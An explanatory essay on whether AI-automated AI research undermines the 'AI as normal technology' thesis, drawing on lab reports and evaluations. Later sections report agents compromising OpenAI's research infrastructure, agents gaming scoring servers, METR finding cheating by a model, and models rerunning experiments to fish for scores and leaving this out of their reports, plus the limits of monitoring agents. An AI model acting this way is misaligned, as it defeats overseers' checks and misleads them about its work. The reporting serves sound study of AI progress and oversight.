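# Automated AI research as an objection to the view of AI as normal technology

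## The normal-technology thesis and the objection from automated research

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that its effects on the economy and society will arrive over decades, at the pace people and institutions learn to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the view in April 2025 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They offered it as an alternative to a view common in the AI industry and among people who fear AI, that AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything and transform the world within a few years.

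One objection to the thesis concerns the use of AI to do AI research. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, already use those models to write code and run experiments. If AI can do this work well enough, a lab could make its systems far more capable without waiting for hospitals, law firms or factories to adopt AI, so slow adoption would no longer hold the technology back.

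### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from research to widespread use into stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is turning those methods into products that people and businesses can use. Diffusion is the spread of those products through an economy, including the changes in work, organisation and sometimes law that people must make before they can use them well. Diffusion is broader than adoption, which is one person's or firm's decision to start using a tool.

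Electricity shows the difference. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan described a steam-age factory in which gears and belts carried power from one massive engine to every machine. When electricity came, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained very little. The gains came once they saw that electric power could go wherever the work was, and rebuilt the factory around the production line. That changed how they trained, hired and supervised workers. The process took about 40 years.

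In later accounts the two authors split diffusion into two parts. Early users find out what a tool is good for and where it fails, and then whole industries adapt. Narayanan told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, in 2025 that industry adaptation takes the longest. He said in the 2026 keynote that it had not really begun even in software engineering, where workers took up AI unusually fast.

Caution also slows diffusion where mistakes could cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Epic, a health-records company, built a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,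 so in testing it had relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to move slowly, and regulators often require them to. Some products, such as self-driving cars, also improve only through real-world use, which slows innovation as well as diffusion.

### Two speeds

The thesis makes claims about two different speeds, and the authors hold them with different degrees of confidence.

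Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because innovation and diffusion are slow, and they say this holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Some readers found the thesis more convincing after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5. In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers they had misunderstood it, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against the thesis.

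Narayanan and Kapoor are more tentative about how fast AI capabilities will advance. They note that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but that researchers in the field tend to crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and it has built on one design, the transformer, for most of the past ten years. They also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that using AI to improve AI might bring "unbounded speedups in methods", but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely.

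So showing that AI is greatly speeding up AI research refutes, at most, the tentative part of the thesis. The main claim was meant to hold even if that happens. To refute it, an objector also has to show that the speedup can have large effects without slow diffusion in between.

### What the terms mean

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It ranges from a model that fixes a researcher's code to one that plans and runs a whole project. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio,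 2026), he reasoned that a machine able to outdo any person at all intellectual work could also design better machines than people can. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release.

People on both sides conflate these ideas. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive improvement and explosive progress are six separate things, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. The term "recursive self-improvement" can also mean different things. Narayanan pointed out in the keynote that a lab could say it had achieved it if a model proposed hundreds of small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Engineers have had software that does this kind of tuning for years. Or the lab could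 mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas feed into the field. The objection requires much more than automated tuning, but probably less than replacing the whole research community, since a lab only has to keep beating its own previous pace.

### The objection in four premises

The fullest early version of the objection is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads within a few years to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its authors dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's positions, on subjects from regulation to the nature of intelligence, but call self-improvement the biggest disagreement. Set out in order, their argument has four premises:

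1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Frontier labs can adopt these systems at once, without waiting for the rest of the economy.
3. The gains compound, because each better system speeds up the work on the next.
4. The results matter before wide adoption, or else people adopt them quickly once a lab releases them.

Premise 1 is a forecast, and some of the people closest to the work have become more confident in it. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier lab Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he now believes AI research will be automated from end to end, a view he called reluctant because the implications are so large. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), gives Clark's odds as 60 percent by 2028. Clark's company is trying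 to automate AI research, which gives him both unusual knowledge and an interest in the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor have begun testing the premise. They gave open-ended research problems to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, and asked experts to judge the results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the experts rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

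Premise 2 concerns how the diffusion argument applies to different adopters. The AI Futures Project recalls that for a hospital to install a prediction tool in the 2010s, its medical director had to sit through long meetings, pay the vendor millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the software and send the doctors to training sessions. A frontier lab faces almost none of these obstacles when it uses its own model. Its staff are as skilled with AI as anyone, and regulators largely leave the work alone. The group also objects more broadly that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most conservative adopters, even though the boldest ones will set the pace.

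This is a persuasive account of who can start quickly, but it is less clear whether a quick start produces a large gain. Narayanan observes that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster. Labs also have meetings, approvals and matters of judgment, and *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that when a firm automates 95 percent of a process, the remaining 5 percent can determine how fast the whole process runs.

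Most of the dispute over premise 3 is about what "gradual" means. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted a gradual increase in automation with a sudden moment at which self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project replied that its own model contains no such moment, and that exponential curves are smooth but can still be dangerously steep. The reply is right that a smooth start is compatible with an explosion, but it is equally compatible with a modest acceleration that levels off. Determining the shape of the curve therefore requires evidence about the research process.

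*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay, lists what that evidence would have to show. Models must be able to keep improving their successors, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the one before, and friction must not cancel the gains as the loop continues. Its author doubts that all three conditions will hold and expects progress closer to linear, with AI central to the work and friction increasing. The AI Futures Project tends to expect better AI to wear down such obstacles. For instance, today's systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill such as driving, but the group sees no reason why that should stay true, or why AI could not come to learn more efficiently than people.

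Premise 4 extends the argument from the lab to the world by two routes, one of which does not require wide adoption. The AI Futures Project thinks three adopters matter most: the labs, the government and the military. A lab with superintelligence could use it to overcome the obstacles that slow everyone else down, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a less exotic version in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan. In that scenario, labs earn just enough from products to keep going and use their best systems almost entirely for further research. The outside world would see little change for some time, then a great deal all at once. Cotra added that the most cautious professions determine when AI takes over the last job, but they can't control when it first does serious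 damage, since a single reckless or hostile user could cause that without waiting for regulators or customers.

The other route is fast adoption after release. People can consult a general-purpose model much as they would a colleague, so they start using it on their own, often without asking their employer. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors reported using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. This evidence gives some support to the fast-adoption route, mostly for uses that don't change how hospitals work. It is weak evidence of how people would adopt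 a system much more capable than any they have seen.

The argument needs all four premises. If the first three hold but the fourth fails, a few companies will own extremely capable AI systems and the economy will still change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have been right about nearly everything except the speed of research.

### The general reply

Narayanan and Kapoor aim their main reply at premise 4. They write in the guide that benefits and risks come about when people deploy AI, and that a long causal chain separates deployment from any gain in capability. Self-improvement changes a system's technical design, but most limits on its power lie outside the system, in regulation, organisations and the time that real-world tests take, and no redesign removes them. A new medicine, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, which can need thousands of patients and ten to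 fifteen years. Narayanan said in the interview with O'Reilly that the arrival of recursive self-improvement would not be "an exception to these patterns".

This is why the original essay gave the subject only a few sentences, which surprised its critics. The AI Futures Project thinks everything depends on self-improvement, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be one more large advance at the invention stage, with the slow stages still to come. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan made the reply more precise by separating four things that people tend to expect together: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He argued that none of them brings about any of the others. A lab might well achieve recursive self-improvement, for example, without putting anyone out of work that year.

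The reply is strong against the prediction that factories and hospitals will change overnight. It is weaker against the other half of premise 4, because handing a lab's research over to a model is itself a "deployment", and it takes place inside a company that holds some of the most valuable software and computing power in the world. If the model misbehaves there, or if its owners gain an advantage that nobody outside knows about, harm can follow even if no customer ever uses the model. The long causal chain that gives society many points at which to step in is shortest in this case.

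Narayanan has conceded part of this. According to the September 2026 note, people can stay in control of heavily automated research if the process keeps enough points of human oversight, but they can lose control under "full RSI", a closed loop without those points. He thinks regulating the closed loop would be better than limiting computing power. Both camps had already agreed that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025.

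Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would count against their thesis. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In the keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes the future effects of AI unlike the past ones, and gave self-improvement as the example. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone built and deployed AI within a decade that could do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful.

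In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra proposed a sign that could appear in less than a decade. She described a case in which outsiders could look inside the labs and saw staff deferring to AI systems across broad areas of work, with the systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan answered that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

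## How AI labs use their own models to build the next ones

Outsiders can't easily look for the sign that Cotra proposed, because labs do their research in private. Two labs published partial accounts of their research in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes how the company's engineers and researchers use its model Claude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September, covers the coding agents in its research organisation. Both companies have an interest in appearing far along, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. But both also give reasons why their figures may overstate the gains, which makes the accounts more useful than ordinary publicity.

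The labs borrowed a scheme for describing this work from the research group Epoch AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits a frontier lab's research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks across these phases and rated how far AI had automated each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

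Anthropic applied the scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Using the company's own model to grade that model's share of the work weakens the measurement, but grading errors alone probably can't explain such a large rise in six months.

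### One development cycle, step by step

A cycle begins when someone chooses a question, such as whether a new way of filtering training data would produce a better model. People still choose most of the questions. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. That alone is weak evidence, since a plan that occupies a team for months may fit on one page, but other accounts agree. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. In early 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that models often failed completely to come up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. Agents can do more once the goal is fixed. In one Anthropic trial, they designed every experiment on a safety problem, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

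The next step, writing code, has changed the most. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work. Staff disagree about the code's quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

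The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is also only part of the job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, as Thomas Kwa (2026) of the AI evaluation organisation METR points out. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

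Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. The engineers decide which tasks to hand over, so the rate depends partly on how well they guess what Claude can do, and it could fall even as the model improved if they tried harder tasks.

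To run an experiment, a researcher has to start a job on a cluster of processors, monitor it and fix whatever breaks. OpenAI reports that agents now do more of the monitoring and are especially good at troubleshooting. Fewer researchers now attend the office hours that several of its teams set up to help with failed experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. In August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute (the processing power that labs use to train models, run experiments and serve users) had also grown significantly, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

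Agents also help read the results, though people still decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment by showing models the first part of real research sessions and asking for the next step. Its best model often chose better than researchers who had gone off course, but rarely better than those who had chosen well. In OpenAI's records, which cover delegated tasks of all kinds, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

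A lab then combines the ideas that worked in a main training run, which can use a large part of the lab's compute. Agents help keep such runs going. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company says this work would normally take two to three days.

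Repairing a training run is easier than deciding what should go into it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

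Finally, the lab evaluates what the new model can do and whether it behaves safely. Models do part of the grading, as Claude does for Anthropic's coding sessions. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up a system, pause work on it or release it. The company has also begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so it now evaluates models during the earlier steps too.

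### What OpenAI means by a research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it says it has done so. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

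OpenAI's most quoted figure is that, by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Kahn reported the new figure as more than three days of research output for every day that human researchers work, but it measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 eight-hour days are 24.8 agent-hours, including the hours of agents that other agents started. That is about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a discovery, and an agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day, so the figure could overstate or understate output.

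### Why labs adopt faster than other firms

The second premise of the objection was that frontier labs can start using these systems at once, and the figures largely support it. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code went from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about fifteen months, while factory owners needed some 40 years to reorganise around electric power. The comparison favours the labs, because writing code is one task and the factories had to change nearly everything they did. Even so, few other industries have handed over such a central task so quickly.

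Part of the reason, as the AI Futures Project argued, is that labs avoid the purchasing and regulation that slow hospitals down. A lab also builds the tool it uses, so the engineers who run into a model's faults work alongside the people who can correct them. It can even build a model mainly for its own use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an unreleased system called Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview, but was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of capability. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, though the company could have had other reasons to hold it back.

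A lab's researchers also know how language models fail. At OpenAI, researchers' use of agents has grown faster than other teams' use. The teams presumably have access to many of the same tools, so much of the difference probably comes from the researchers' expertise and the kind of work they do.

Researchers at a lab can use agents on a scale that few customers would pay for. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI services a day, at the prices the company charges outside developers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the median had stayed near $150 from June into July and then climbed steeply. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers roughly quadrupled their use of AI within weeks, before any customer had the model.

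But adoption inside the lab is uneven. OpenAI's researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. Kahn takes this to mean that a few people have worked out how to manage many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. Some of the gap may come from different jobs, since OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. But the gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between adopting a tool and learning to use it well. Frontier labs seem to go through the same stages as other firms, but much faster.

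### Friction inside the lab

Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The company now uses an automated Claude reviewer to read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the reviewer is useful, but it would still have missed two thirds of them. A lab that removed human review now would be accepting more mistakes in return for speed.

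Agents have also made it easy to produce ideas and prototypes, and Anthropic says its staff now have far more of them than they can pursue. Choosing among them matters most when the choice commits compute. Ball expects labs to keep allocating compute through bureaucratic process and office politics for as long as it is scarce. A researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to give it compute. Agents could test the idea faster and give the researcher better evidence, but they can't settle a disagreement about what the company should build.

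A lab's use of its own agents is also limited by how far it can trust them, because it has to know what they are doing on its systems. Most of this checking is now automatic. Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its monitoring software had blocked about 0.002 percent of them, IT之家 reported. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts of finished work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Monitoring therefore takes little human time, but this relies on the software to catch what matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to become harder. In an essay that Kahn quotes, he writes that the reasoning that models write out as they work is becoming a less reliable guide to their intentions. He predicts that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress in general.

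Security concerns have already interrupted OpenAI's research. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent over the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so total computing use hardly changed.

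This episode can support either side. OpenAI restricted its most advanced model because of a safety concern, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a cautious organisation to do. Yet the pause lasted only two weeks, whereas a hospital might need months to bring back a diagnostic tool it had suspended, and OpenAI soon put most of the displaced computing power to other uses. The steady total of computing use suggests that a restriction on one model will slow a lab less than the lost computing time would imply. Research may still have slowed, since experiments on an older model may teach a lab less about the next one.

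### Lambert's argument and the usage data

*Lossy self-improvement*, by the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, forecasts nearly linear progress because of this kind of friction. Lambert accepts that engineering is already becoming automated. He expects basic model research to follow, with agents choosing settings and running minor experiments themselves. He sees no simple route from there to a third stage, in which agents discover new kinds of AI. As a lab applies more agents and compute to a problem, a larger share of the effort is repeated or wasted.

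Lambert bases this on the "complexity brake," an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The passage Lambert quotes cites the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a poor guide here because they measure legal filings, and because the technologies of the twentieth century came after the peak. Lambert's better evidence comes from experience training models. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

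Lambert thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's error on a test set. But lowering that error doesn't always make a model more useful to people, and the best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures at once. Lambert also recalls that during a PhD from 2017 to 2022, people were enthusiastic about software that would design models automatically, but it never changed Lambert's own work. Lambert expects language models to do more than that software did, but not to replace top researchers any time soon.

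The usage data suggest that agents can do a wider range of work than this, and that the range is growing. Claude's 76 percent success rate is for problems with no clear specification, and OpenAI's researchers now use agents in every phase of research. But even the most open-ended coding task serves a goal that a person chose, and both labs report that people still decide the direction of research, which supports Lambert on that point. Anthropic disputes how much this matters. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, a lab could move considerably faster without automating its best researchers' judgment, though it might still wait years for the next breakthrough.

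Lambert is most concerned that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher who goes from one agent to three or four gains a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also resemble one another, so they tend to propose similar solutions. OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays is still in the range where Lambert expects large gains, so it can't refute the prediction. Researchers whose usage is over ten times the median would make a better test, but OpenAI reports how much they use and not how much more they achieve. Some agents now start other agents, so the researcher doesn't have to think of every task, but Lambert expects the models to run short of useful tasks before long too.

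Lambert's other friction is the politics of resources. Early automated improvements cost less than a million dollars a day in compute, but no company will give agents billions of dollars' worth without executives deciding what to bet on. Lambert says this slows progress only slightly, but is more important as a reason to doubt that AI will escape human control. OpenAI's account fits the first claim. Its managers cut off much of Astra's compute within days, but the research organisation as a whole kept using nearly as much as before. The second claim looks less secure, because the July restrictions came after agents had compromised the company's systems.

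Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less, even on the most complex tasks. If friction were already growing as fast as Lambert expects, they should have had to step in more often as the work became harder. METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. These findings are evidence against a slowdown soon, but they are little help in judging whether one will come later, when the easy improvements have run out. Outsiders can't examine METR's reasoning about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

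## Whether machine learning research is easier to automate than other research

Machine learning research has several features that should make it easier to automate than most other research. The work is digital, a program can often score the results, and a researcher can run many small experiments at once, each taking minutes or hours. Socher (2026) summarized the argument in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*: "AI is code and AI can code now." Richard Socher's company, Recursive, wants to automate AI research first and then apply the system to other sciences. These features are relevant to the objection's first premise, that AI systems can do AI research, and researchers have now tested agents often enough to see how much each feature helps.

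### Digital work

A machine learning agent can read earlier papers, write code, run an experiment and write up the result entirely on a computer, while a drug developer has to wait for clinical trials and a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

Models have since improved quickly at engineering. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Clark in Import AI, the longest time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026. Models have also become much better at reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that they succeeded about 20 percent of the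 time on one test of this in 2024 and had nearly solved it fifteen months later.

Even digital research depends on things outside the computer, such as the supply of processors for large experiments. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that researchers may need data from real-world experiments, and that other bottlenecks may be unknown because they haven't limited research yet.

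### Results that a program can score

Agents do best when they can make a change, measure the result and try again. Anthropic tests every model it releases on a task of this kind. Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean the company can train its real models 52 times faster. But the task stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 measures progress at this kind of work.

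Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger public test, with 153 runs across 18 models. The agents' task was to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set level of error. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe took 2,600. Each run had eight high-end processors and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than a week. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent. No model found a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked all resembled ones in the research literature, which was presumably in the models' training data.

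Recursive's automated research system beat the human records on three tasks, according to Socher. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks whether the result came from cheating or chance, and chooses the next experiment. The first task was to train the best possible small model in five minutes. The system lowered the error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte, enough to reach the old record's quality 1.3 times as fast. The second task was to train a model to a set error as quickly as possible, and the system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On the third, it wrote faster versions of 235 kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic, and closed 18 percent of the gap between the previous best score and the estimated optimum.

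These gains look small beside Anthropic's 52 times, but Recursive started from code that people had already worked hard to improve. The training race alone had 83 record-setting human contributions. In the five-minute task, Recursive's system changed the model's design as well as its settings. It added lookup tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring pieces of text, although this change was related to existing techniques.

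Some of this work is already used in real products. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels the company uses to serve its models, and that this and other kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20 percent. Kernels suit agents unusually well because a program can check whether the new code gives the right answer and runs faster, and few other parts of AI research have such a complete test of success.

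Where the test is incomplete, an agent may raise its score without doing the work. METR encountered this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. R&D World reported that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, but METR (2026) considered none of its figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

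### Quick experiments and many agents

Anthropic's weak-supervision project had every advantage the field can offer: a clear score, short experiments and a team of agents working in parallel. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The researchers used two small models, so each training run took less than two hours. They scored every method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

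(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

A method scores 0 if the strong student model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

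The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. With enough submissions, an agent can fit its method to the test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that they hadn't used in the search, so its success didn't come only from fitting the test. Another of their methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

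The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the coding data, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak supervisor irrelevant. The researchers patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions would have stopped some of the cheating only if the limit had been about ten over hundreds of hours, which would have removed much of the quick feedback that makes the field easy to automate.

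Small experiments may also give results that don't hold for large models. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

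Later results on transfer from small models to larger ones are better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is a modest increase, given that one of the original models was as small as Gemma-2-2B. But Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. Latent Space also reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had used an agent-driven loop to find about 20 changes to a small chat model that also worked on other models. A lab can therefore learn something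 about large models from small experiments, but it has to check each result at the larger size, where experiments are slower and cost more.

A lab can easily run many copies of an agent, but this helps less than one would expect from their number, because without some human direction the copies may pursue the same few ideas. When Wen and colleagues let all nine agents choose their own starting points, most converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. The team got better results faster when people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. This supports Lambert's concern that agents are too similar to divide up a problem well. Similarly, in the August project, 98 percent of the methods Claude proposed against sycophancy used the same published technique.

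### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could find an idea they had not already read. Epoch AI gave 3,000 processor-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither could use the internet.

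Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report barely mentioned these reruns, and Sol's report omitted its own.

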